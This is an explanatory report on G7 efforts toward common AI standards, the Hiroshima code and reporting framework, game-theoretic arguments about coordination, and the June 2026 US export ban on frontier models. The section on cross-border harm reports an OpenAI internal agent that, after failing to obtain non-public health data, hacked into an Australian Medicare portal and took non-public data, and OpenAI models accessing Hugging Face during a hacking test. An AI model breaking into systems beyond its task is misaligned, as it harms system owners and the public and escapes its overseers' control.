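# Shared AI standards in the G7, and how export controls on frontier models divide allies

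## What the G7 is, and what standards and export controls do

The Group of Seven, or G7, is an informal group of wealthy democracies whose leaders meet once a year. Since 2023 its governments have worked on common ways to test, report on and manage the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all such models built in G7 countries come from American companies. In June 2026 the United States used export law to bar foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from two of these models, which showed the governments seeking common rules that one member could cut off the others' access.

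The G7 leaders met days later at Evian in France. Euronews (2026) reported that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies joined them, and DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026) listed access to advanced systems among the summit's key topics. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, attributed this to two shocks. One was the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that showed how vulnerable government and company computer systems were, and the other was the American ban.

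### The G7 and its texts

The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union (EU) also takes part, represented by the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* calls the EU a "nonenumerated" member. The seven countries alone produced about $55 trillion in 2025, roughly 45 percent of the world total.

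Despite that economic weight, the G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7*. It has no underlying treaty and works by consensus, as Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* explains. So no majority can outvote a member, and no G7 court can hear a complaint against one. A government that breaks a G7 promise may annoy the other members, but it faces no formal penalty from the group.

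The G7 has little organisation beyond its presidency, which passes from state to state each January. The presiding government sets the year's priorities, hosts the summit, arranges the ministers' meetings, pays for the work and chooses which outside countries to invite. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The EU never holds it. The United States, which cut off its allies in June 2026, takes over in January 2027 and will set the agenda for that year.

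Below the leaders' level, ministers meet in separate "tracks". The French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* lists seven: finance, trade, foreign affairs, development, home affairs, the digital sector and the environment. AI belongs mainly to the digital track, but other tracks also cover it. For example, France put competition in the AI sector on the finance ministers' programme for 2026.

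These meetings produce several types of text, and they differ in whose agreement they need.

All the G7 leaders must agree to a *leaders' statement*. The *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), from Evian, begins "We, the Leaders of the G7", and three guest countries (Egypt, Kenya and South Korea) added their support. The French Foreign Ministry lists nine leaders' texts from Evian, which are called statements, declarations or calls, though their status varies less than their names. None has AI in its title, but in the growth statement the leaders gave their finance ministers and central bank governors a task in view of the "rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models.

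A *ministerial declaration* also requires consensus, but only among the ministers of one track, so it carries less political weight than a statement by presidents and prime ministers. The G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings* lists one on digital matters and technology from Paris on 29 May 2026, about two weeks before the Evian summit.

A *chair's statement*, or chair's summary, is the host's own account of the meeting. It can cover subjects on which the leaders issue no joint statement, as it did at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had asked for short joint statements on single subjects because a dispute over a matter such as Ukraine could have prevented agreement on one long communiqué, according to The Logic's *Trump-less G7 summit produces consensus on AI, quantum and critical minerals*. The leaders agreed on AI, quantum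 technology and several other subjects, but not on Ukraine. According to The Hill Times' *G7 summit wraps without reaching full consensus on Ukraine*, a Canadian official said nobody had drafted a joint statement on Ukraine because detailed wording acceptable to every member did not seem feasible. Carney covered the war in his summary instead. The summary, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, does not use "we" in its account of the economic talks, but says that leaders "discussed", "considered" and "acknowledged".

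Observers disagree about how much agreement such a summary reflects. The Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit* says the members need not agree to it. Kirton (2025), in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit*, described both the joint texts and the summary as "agreed by all members". The Ukraine episode fits the first reading better, because Canada used the summary where members had not agreed. It is therefore safest to read a passage on AI that appears only under the chair's name as the host's view of where the discussion stood.

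Members act on many of their promises. By Kirton's figures, they have complied with 74% of the G7's summit commitments on AI and quantum technology, and the United States with 76%. For the AI, quantum and digital commitments made at Kananaskis, the average was 91% and the American figure 84%. These rates are respectable for a body that cannot compel its members. But they measure only whether governments kept their promises, and because the G7 works by consensus, each government helps decide how much to promise.

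### Frontier models and who builds them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called *model weights*, which the developer sets by training the model on data. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights and offer *hosted access*, where the customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on machines the developer controls, and the customer receives only the answer. The difference hardly matters to most users day to day, but it matters a great deal when a government steps in, because a developer can switch off hosted access, while nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.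 On 16 June 2026, the day before the Evian statement on growth was published, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the top model in its ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was "currently unavailable".

Such rankings rest on *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might evaluate a model's hacking ability by giving it programs with known flaws and counting how many flaws it finds and exploits. They might evaluate its safeguards by posing as a malicious user and counting how often it helps. The Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis measures ability but not safeguards. It combines nine evaluations, including tests of software engineering, physics problems and reasoning over professional documents.

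In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. The highest-ranked model from another company was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies are American. Readers can compare the leading model with the best from Mistral, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, using Artificial Analysis' developer pages *Anthropic*, *Mistral* and *Cohere*.

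| G7 member | Developer | Its highest-scoring model | Index score, autumn 2026 | Who can hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | The developer |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | Anyone |
| Canada | Cohere | Command A+ | 6 | Anyone |

Small revisions to the index that autumn could shift a score slightly, but the 39-point gap between first and second in this table is far too wide for them to explain. As of late 2026, the United States is the only G7 member with companies clearly at the frontier.

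In early September, the seven developers that Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked highest were five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Google) and two Chinese ones (Moonshot and Z.AI). The research group Epoch AI, which combines test results into its own index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser measure, the number of notable models each country released in 2025. It counts 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, which is not a G7 member.

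Google DeepMind complicates any count by country. It is based in London, and a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists its Gemini 3 Pro model under the United Kingdom, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. The British listing is reasonable as a guide to where skilled researchers work, though American ownership probably matters more to which government could cut off the others.

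The other members could rely on models whose weights they can keep, but they would give up some capability. In the first part of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The origin of those models is a harder problem. The four open-weight models that Artificial Analysis ranked highest in June were all Chinese, and the top two each scored 44, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60. (The company has since rebuilt its index, so the June scores can't be compared with those in the table.) A French ministry that wants a model no foreign government can switch off can run Mistral's, which is well behind, or a Chinese one, which raises security questions.

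### What "standard" can mean

G7 governments may mean any of several things when they call for common AI standards. In general, a *standard* is an agreed way of doing, measuring or reporting something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Engineers mostly use the word "standard" to mean a technical standard, a detailed document drafted by a committee of experts at a specialist body. These bodies are chiefly the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it follows the standard, and a customer can insist on the certificate before signing a contract.

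Diplomats often use "standard" to mean a code of conduct, a list of things companies promise to do, usually written in much more general language than a technical standard. The G7 has one for developers of advanced AI, which came out of the Hiroshima Process it began in 2023. A code might include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release without specifying which tests to run or what result should stop the release.

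The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a regulator can fine a company that ignores them. The G7 can endorse a technical standard or write a code, but only a legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute, can create a legal duty. Lawmakers often set a broad duty and let companies show that they have met it by following a technical standard, so a standard that began as voluntary can become hard to avoid.

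Governments can also make their rules compatible to different degrees. Suppose, for example, that France and Japan both limit how hot the handle of an electric kettle may get.

*Harmonisation* means they adopt the same limit and the same test. The manufacturer then makes one kettle for both markets, but neither government can tighten its rule alone without ending the arrangement.

Under *mutual recognition*, each country keeps its own limit but accepts kettles that have passed the other's tests. Japanese shops may then sell a kettle that meets the French limit but not the Japanese one. Japan will agree to this only if it trusts French laboratories and thinks the French limit is good enough.

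*Interoperability* requires less. The two governments set different limits and decide for themselves which kettles to admit, but they agree on where to put the thermometer, how long to boil the water and how to record the result. One laboratory test produces a report that each government checks against its own limit. The manufacturer pays for only one test, though the kettle may still fail in one of the countries.

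For a frontier model, the laboratory report would be an evaluation, for example of how much the model would help someone attack a computer network. Interoperable rules would let the developer run that evaluation once and send the results to several governments. With mutual recognition, one government's approval would also give the developer access to the other members' markets. Harmonisation would require the members to agree on how much of that ability is too much, which they can't settle by measurement because it depends on what risk they consider acceptable.

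### Export control

An *export control* is a law that requires a government licence to supply listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. Governments have long used such laws for weapons and for "dual-use" items, such as certain machine tools, chemicals and computer chips, which have both civilian and military uses. Officials assess each application by looking at the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they are likely to use it. The government can then grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse.

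A safety standard concerns whether a product is fit for use, whoever the user is, while an export control concerns who may have it. A manufacturer whose kettle fails a safety standard can redesign it and try again. But governments often restrict exports of a product precisely because it works well. A frontier model could pass every safety evaluation the G7 might agree on and still need a licence to reach a customer in Berlin or Tokyo. The developer could not resolve the objection by changing the model, except by making it less capable.

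Common standards also need the consent of every country that will share them, whereas a single government can impose an export control, overnight if its law allows. If the leading companies are all in its jurisdiction, the control affects everyone else.

Standards and export controls can start from the same evidence. If an evaluation shows that a model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, a safety regulator may demand stronger safeguards before anyone uses it, while an export official may conclude that no foreigner should use it at all. A developer that shares its test results under a common standard could therefore supply the grounds for an export control that shuts out the allies who asked for the tests.

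## Why allied democracies want common AI standards

European leaders still asked for common rules at Evian, days after the United States had cut them off. French President Emmanuel Macron called for international regulation, DPA reported, and said several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards in the coming months. He wanted to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten computer security. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wanted the most powerful models to stay trustworthy and safe, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted every country to have access to the benefits. Common standards could help with security and safety, but much less with access, because an export control can still cut it off.

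Industry groups ask for something narrower. In TECHNATION's *2026 TECH7 Joint Declaration* (2026), nine trade associations from the G7 countries and the EU urged the digital ministers to support "open, interoperable, secure, and innovation-driven digital ecosystems". Interoperability does not require identical limits. One of the declaration's nine themes is devoted to AI, and it concerns deploying AI in strategic sectors.

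The American government has been more guarded. A 2019 executive order told federal agencies to "develop international standards to promote and protect" American priorities, according to a plan from NIST (2019), the government's standards institute. In September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together, AAP News' *'Wait and see'* reported from the United Nations. The two positions are compatible, since common technical standards may help a country's companies sell abroad, while joint limits may hold them back.

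Supporters of common standards rely on five main arguments, about harm, trust, cost, competition between governments and influence over the rest of the world.

### Harm that crosses borders

If a model built in one country can do damage in another that has little power over the developer, the second country's safety depends partly on the first country's rules. A common standard would give it some say in those rules. *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) made an early version of this argument, observing that AI applications are not easily confined to one jurisdiction, which limits what national law can enforce.

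Two incidents in 2026 supported the premise about damage. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, warned that OpenAI models had accessed Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs and found that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, had broken into an Australian government website in June.

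Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, an internal one without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. In *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), Anthony Albanese said he did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information.

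His office learned of the breach about three months after it happened.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June: the agent enters the portal | 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 |
| 10 September | About 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 9 |

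A shared rule on incident reports could have shortened the second and third of these periods. OpenAI had planned to give the agencies a detailed account once it finished investigating, and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). If the company had been required to send a first report within three days of discovery, it would have sent the email almost four weeks earlier. It also wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. A named contact in each government would have helped. Earlier notice also mattered because the flaw in the portal was still there on 15 September, when Services Australia's staff confirmed it, so other attackers might have used it all summer.

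But better reporting could have saved at most 38 of the 92 days. For the other 54, OpenAI had not recorded the breach, so it had nothing to report. Only closer monitoring of its own agents or better defences on the portal would have helped. Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the breach exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defences, which Australia can fix without an international agreement.

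A sharing scheme also depends on someone being required to write the report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers serious incidents, but state officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Medicare breach, in which apparently no personal data was taken, might well have fallen below it too. Australia is an American ally outside the G7, so it would have received no reports from a scheme limited to members.

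The injured country has some power over the developer. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to apologise to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, where he promised that the company would report future incidents immediately, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. A company that wants Australian customers has reason to listen to Australian politicians, but they can press it only about incidents they know of. The Medicare case is therefore a stronger argument for shared incident reports, with a low threshold for reporting and a short deadline, than for a full set of common rules.

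### Trust in the tests

A health ministry that buys hosted access to a frontier model does not receive the model's weights, and it may have no staff who could examine them. It has to rely on tests that others ran. If it doubts the developer's results, it needs a test from someone it trusts, and a common standard is one way to provide that.

Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. They describe SB 53 as a compromise in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. There is some reason to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had alleged in September that OpenAI had not published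 risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model. If the allegation is true, foreign ministries could not have relied on those assessments.

Standards can also reveal information that developers would not otherwise release. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argued that when a laboratory makes a credible public commitment to a specific standard, outsiders learn something about its practices without complete openness, which could itself be dangerous.

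A common standard may not produce results that governments can trust. If seven governments accept the same company-run test, they have no more assurance than one government would. They gain assurance from an independent tester that they trust and that has enough access to the model. This doesn't require identical laws, so it is an argument for mutual recognition of test laboratories.

### The cost of testing

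Developers sell the same model in many countries. If each government requires its own evaluation, and the evaluations measure much the same thing, most of the repeated work is wasted. A shared set of tests would free money and staff for more useful work.

Cihon lists reduced duplication of effort among the established benefits of international standards. He notes that certification under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, can cost upwards of $100,000 per facility. Seven such certificates, one for each G7 country, would cost $700,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, though smaller companies would feel the expense more. AI evaluations may cost far more than an environmental audit, but delay is probably the larger burden, since a developer with a finished model may have to wait for the slowest government.

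Cihon acknowledges that these savings could make AI less safe, because more efficient deployment would draw resources into AI research and might encourage developers to race. He therefore argues that the standards should include safety practices and a means of enforcing them. The trade associations have asked for interoperability, which would be enough to avoid duplicate tests.

### Competition to have the laxest rules

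Governments want AI companies for the jobs, tax revenue and prestige they bring. If companies prefer countries with lax rules, each government has a reason to weaken its safeguards, and all may end up with weaker safeguards than they wanted. Cihon feared such a "race to the bottom". A common minimum standard would prevent it if governments kept to the standard.

Some evidence counts against the premise about companies. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed compulsory monitoring of frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which might have caught the Medicare breach in June. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it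 passed. It also said it wanted the American states to move in a compatible direction that could lead to a national standard. Its change of position shows that a large developer sometimes accepts stricter rules, especially when they are uniform and its reputation has suffered, but developers may still consider strictness when they choose where to work.

According to Cato Unbound's summary of a debate on his work, the political scientist Daniel Drezner rejected the idea of a general race to the bottom. Large markets are one reason to agree with him. If the EU applies its rules to every model sold there, a developer gains little by moving to a laxer country, because it must still follow EU rules to reach European customers. Market access gives governments less influence over models that are not yet on sale. The Medicare agent was internal, so a rule on sales might never have applied to it.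 Competition between governments is therefore most worrying for rules on training and internal testing, which bind a developer mainly in the country where it does that work.

### Rules for the rest of the world

Many supporters also want democracies to write the world's AI rules before China does. Their argument holds only if early rules tend to last, the allies' markets are large enough to spread them, and the allies can agree.

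The first assumption is plausible. Cihon points to the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which requires member states to use international standards except where these would be unsuitable. A country that gets its preferred test into an international standard can therefore influence regulation in other member states.

Common standards could also help the G7 members set rules that other countries follow. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, Drezner argued that governments with large markets, then the United States and the EU, set the rules for others. He thought agreement among the great powers was both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 and later pressed other countries to adopt the task force's rules against money laundering. But China's market is now far larger than when Drezner wrote.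 By his test, the G7 members could probably set AI rules for themselves and many smaller countries, but not for the world without China, which has proposed its own international AI organisation.

The weakest assumption is that the members can agree. The Evian leaders issued no joint declaration on AI access, and Trump's position at the United Nations was far from Macron's. Dynamic Business reported that more than 20 countries, including Australia, had called for AI to remain under human direction and control, and that neither the United States nor China had signed.

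Drezner explained such failures by the cost of adjustment, meaning what a country must spend or give up to change its rules. When the great powers find that cost too high, they refuse to change. A critic replying in Cato Unbound (2007) objected that Drezner relied on this one factor, and suggested climate policy as a test of the theory. On Drezner's account, agreeing on standards for frontier AI should be easier now than later, because few governments have old testing systems to replace. But a quick agreement might achieve little. Another reply, Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), took up his term "sham standards" for international rules too loose to have any real effect.

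### Agreements that hold by themselves and agreements that need checking

Cihon distinguishes two kinds of standards by their adopters' incentives. A *network standard*, such as the Wi-Fi protocol, is useful to each adopter because others use it too. An *enforced standard*, such as a pollution limit, burdens the adopter and mainly benefits others.

Suppose Canada and Japan have each designed a test of how well a model can hack. Both gain if they use the same test, but each prefers its own. In the table, Canada's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better.

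| | Japan uses Canada's test | Japan uses Japan's test |
|---|---|---|
| Canada uses Canada's test | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Canada uses Japan's test | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If Japan and Canada agree on Canada's test, Japan gets 3 and Canada gets 4. Japan would get only 1 if it alone went back to its own test, and Canada would also get only 1 if it left. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, so it is self-enforcing. The same is true of an agreement on Japan's test.

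The difficulty is choosing between the two tests. If the governments can't consult each other, the game has an equilibrium in which each insists on its own test with probability 3/5. They then fail to match 52% of the time and average 2.2 each, which is less than either would get if both used the other's test. A forum where they can talk is therefore useful, even if it can't punish anyone. They could also divide the work, using Canada's test for hacking and Japan's for biological risks, and average 3.5 each.

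The political scientist Krasner studied this kind of bargaining in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), which covers broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing by satellite. He found that states mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the "Pareto frontier", the set of outcomes where one side can gain only if another loses, such as 4, 3 and 3, 4 in the table. The choice depended largely on national power. States created common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the division of benefits alone. They created none for broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was uneven and states disagreed on basic principles.

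In the game, a more powerful country can get its own test adopted. If the United States replaces Canada, its payoff from failing to match rises to 3.5, because it has the leading developers and can manage with its own test. It will use that test whatever Japan does, so Japan's best reply is to adopt it and take 3. If both countries could get 3.5 without matching, each would keep its own test and there would be no agreement, which is Drezner's case of high adjustment costs. The EU's large market gives it some power over the United States, since American companies lose money if the EU doesn't accept their test results.

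In the second game, each country decides whether to be strict or lax with its developers.

| | Japan is strict | Japan is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Canada is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Canada is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Canada and Japan each choose strict or lax AI standards in this example, and higher scores are better. If Japan is strict, Canada gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If Japan is lax, Canada gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. Canada therefore does better by being lax whatever Japan does, and the same is true for Japan. Both end up with 2, although they would each have got 3 if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A signed promise to be strict doesn't change any of the scores.

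The promise can hold if the game repeats and cheating is detected. Suppose each government values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and permanently relaxes its own standards once it catches the other cheating. A government that cheats gains 1 a year until it is caught, then loses 1 a year forever. If detection takes *k* years, the total gain is (1 − *d*^*k*)/(1 − *d*) and the total loss is *d*^*k*/(1 − *d*), so cheating brings no net gain when *d*^*k* is at least 1/2. This requires *d* to be at least 0.5 if detection takes one year, 0.71 if it takes two, and 0.84 if it takes four. If cheating is never detected, no amount of patience is enough, so verification matters in this game, although it hardly matters in the first.

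Certification is a common form of verification, and companies sometimes accept a lot of it. Cihon reports that ISO 14001, which requires regular audits, had produced over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries by 2017. He adds that the standard has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

Shared vocabulary, test formats and incident report layouts resemble the first game. Rules that make developers delay a release, monitor internal models or admit embarrassing failures resemble the second. International bodies have done more work on the first, easier kind. Cihon found that most of their standards aimed to make products work together, and he doubted that a standard for safety in basic research would appear without a concerted effort. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeated his finding that work on AI standards concentrated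 on market efficiency and ethics, and added that people who call for frontier safety standards often don't make clear which type they mean.

The second game also assumes two countries with similar temptations. Most G7 members have no frontier developer, so they have little to gain today from lax standards. The United States has the greatest temptation, and because the others have few frontier developers, they would have to retaliate in some other way, such as by restricting access to their markets.

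Many AI questions involve both coordination and the risk of cheating. For example, governments must agree on a form for incident reports and then make sure that companies fill it in honestly. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that states normally have to bargain over a deal first and enforce it afterwards. He therefore criticised scholars, including Krasner, for asking whether coordination or cheating was the main obstacle.

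He also showed that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but can make them harder to reach. In the first game, suppose the chosen test will stay in place until a fixed date ten years away. If Japan accepts Canada's test now, it collects 30 points over the decade. If it holds out for three years and Canada then gives in, it collects 31. If the test will stay in place for only two years, Japan collects 6 points by accepting at once and 5 by holding out for one year. A short trial agreement should therefore be easier to reach than a permanent one. But it suits test formats better than costly safeguards, because a government that expects the agreement to end soon has less to lose by cheating.

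## What the G7 has agreed on AI

G7 governments have agreed on a general, voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and on a voluntary questionnaire about how developers follow it. They have not agreed on a test of frontier models that all of them would accept, or on a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 took up AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when its digital ministers agreed to pursue responsible AI. CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of the group's texts and related news, includes a Japan Times report on that meeting. The G7 leaders then set up the Hiroshima Process, named after the city that hosted their summit that year, and published its code of conduct in October 2023.

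The code consists of eleven actions for developers. The table groups them by purpose and keeps the code's own numbers.

| Purpose | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Reducing risk | Find and reduce risks during development and before release (1); look for weaknesses and misuse after release (2); protect models against theft and attack (6) |
| Informing others | Publish what a model can and can't do (3); share information about incidents (4); disclose policies for managing risk (5) |
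| Content and data | Mark AI-generated content where technically feasible (7); protect personal data and intellectual property (11) |
| Research and methods | Give priority to safety research (8) and to uses such as climate, health and education (9); help develop and adopt technical standards (10) |

Developers have their own reasons to take some of these actions. A company that guards its model weights also protects its most valuable property. Other actions can cost it money, for instance if it finds a risk late and has to delay a release.

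The wording of the more demanding actions gives companies a lot of discretion. Developers should "work towards" sharing information about incidents with governments and others, and the code sets no deadline. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but could still have claimed to be working towards responsible sharing.

### The reporting framework

For its first year, the code had no regular way for outsiders to learn who was following it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 developed a framework for this with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies. According to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published by the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, the framework offers a standard way to track how developers apply the code. It should also make their safety measures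 easier to compare and help spread good practice.

It works in three steps. A developer volunteers, since no government can require it to take part. It then answers a questionnaire, which in its original version had seven parts:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about models
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
- marking AI-generated content
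- researching safety
- serving wider human interests

Finally, the OECD publishes the answers on its website. No auditor has to confirm them, so readers learn what a company says about itself.

Participation started low but has grown. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that 19 organisations answered the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published answers from 31 organisations to version 2.0. Seven Japanese companies took part each time, so the number of other respondents doubled from 12 to 24. The Hiroshima Process's Friends Group of supporting governments had 69 countries and the EU as members in August 2026, but Akinai points out that a bigger group doesn't by itself produce more reports.

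The changes members wanted in the revision suggest where they thought the first version fell short. In December 2025 their ministers encouraged the OECD to provide guidance to help readers understand the published reports. At the Paris meeting in May 2026, Japan's representative, Noriko Horiuchi, hoped the revision would bring in more small and medium-sized enterprises, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). Having clearer reports, and more of them, would be useful but wouldn't help readers find out whether the answers are true. Small companies also rarely build frontier models, so their answers would reveal little about the greatest risks.

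Comparing the answers is difficult too. Suppose the questionnaire asks two developers how they test for dangerous abilities. One writes that ten outside biologists spent six weeks trying to get the model to help with a pathogen, and gives the results. The other writes that it tests rigorously with leading experts. Both answer the question, but only the first gives a foreign government anything to assess. The ITU stresses that comparing AI systems requires clear quality metrics for the tests, and a shared questionnaire doesn't supply them.

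A published answer still has some value, because journalists, customers and former employees can hold the company to it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving out risk assessments because OpenAI had publicly committed to producing them. The framework could create more such commitments if the answers are specific enough for someone to show that a company has broken them.

### From adoption to security

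For most of 2025 the G7 gave more attention to spreading AI than to controlling it. In June its leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity at Kananaskis to encourage innovation and the adoption of secure, responsible and trustworthy AI. The industry, digital and technology ministers continued this work in Montréal on 9 December.

By the time ministers met in Montréal, Canada had launched a blueprint showing how small businesses could use AI. G7 members had set up a network of public-sector AI leaders and were building a catalogue of AI tools that governments could share. Scott, in *G7 France*, credits the Kananaskis summit with "concrete, actionable initiatives" on digital technology, which seems fair, at least on AI adoption.

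The ministers did much less on safety. The G7 declaration from Montréal does not mention frontier models or the use of AI in cyberattacks or weapons. The ministers "recognized" the reporting framework's role and the interest in its continued use, but did not promise to persuade their own companies to report under it.

Less than six months later, the digital ministers made secure AI their first priority in Paris. The G7 declaration of 29 May 2026 covers design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and misuse by people who want to attack computers or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The ministers wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks.

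The ministers' main promise was to start discussions before the end of France's presidency on making AI risk assessments easier to compare. The discussions would include the OECD and members of an international network of government evaluation bodies. If they succeeded, they would bring interoperability rather than harmonisation. The ministers also planned further talks between national experts on detecting AI-generated content.

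The G7 ministers agreed more fully on terminology. Developers use "open" for anything from a model with published weights to one whose training data and code are also public. The ministers said this ambiguity could undermine trust, and issued a joint document to clarify the terms.

Other papers from Paris carry less weight. France produced several as G7 president, including one on AI agents by Inria, its national institute for digital research. The ministers only "noted" France's efforts on them, meaning they acknowledged the papers without endorsing their contents. *Ｇ７デジタル・技術大臣会合について* (2026), a briefing by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, marks which documents were joint and which came only from the presidency.

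In mid-May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, a lower-level body, published the minimum elements of a software bill of materials for AI systems. Germany and Italy had negotiated these elements, and they were the most technical agreement the G7 reached that spring. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so when someone finds a flaw in one component, users can check whether their own software contains it.

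An agreement on a common list of components, like one on a common vocabulary or questionnaire, is self-enforcing. It is useful even to governments that disagree about how dangerous a model is, but it doesn't require any developer to delay a release.

### The dispute over energy

CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* describes AI's energy impact as a key sticking point with the United States in the Paris talks. France wanted the G7 to recognise the problem of how much electricity and materials AI consumes. After months of negotiation, the ministers recognised it only in terms of energy consumption.

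In the final text, the ministers recognised that AI would put growing pressure on energy grids "at current energy production levels", which implies that more power stations would solve the problem. They also said they would "strive" to support solutions that preserve natural resources, and acknowledged that sharing knowledge voluntarily is important. They did not mention climate, carbon or emissions. The published energy passage contains two stray closing brackets. These are probably left over from an earlier draft, since diplomats put disputed words in square brackets while they negotiate.

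Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, defended the result, saying France had wanted recognition that the issue needed discussion, which the United States had not accepted at the start of the talks. She also thought it "highly ambitious" to expect precise and robust action from Washington. The result was real but very limited progress for a group that works by consensus.

The text is weak even though technical methods were available. The Direction générale des Entreprises, part of the French economy ministry, had published an overview of ways to measure AI's use of energy and other resources. One of them, from the French standards body AFNOR, sets out how to calculate and reduce AI's environmental impact. The ministers noted the French effort but went no further. One member's objection is enough to stop the G7 from adopting a common method.

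### What the leaders agreed at Evian

The single paragraph on frontier models in the leaders' growth statement of 17 June contains requests to officials and no duties for companies. The G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors and technology companies. They asked the Cyber Expert Group, made up of cyber specialists from financial authorities, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups.

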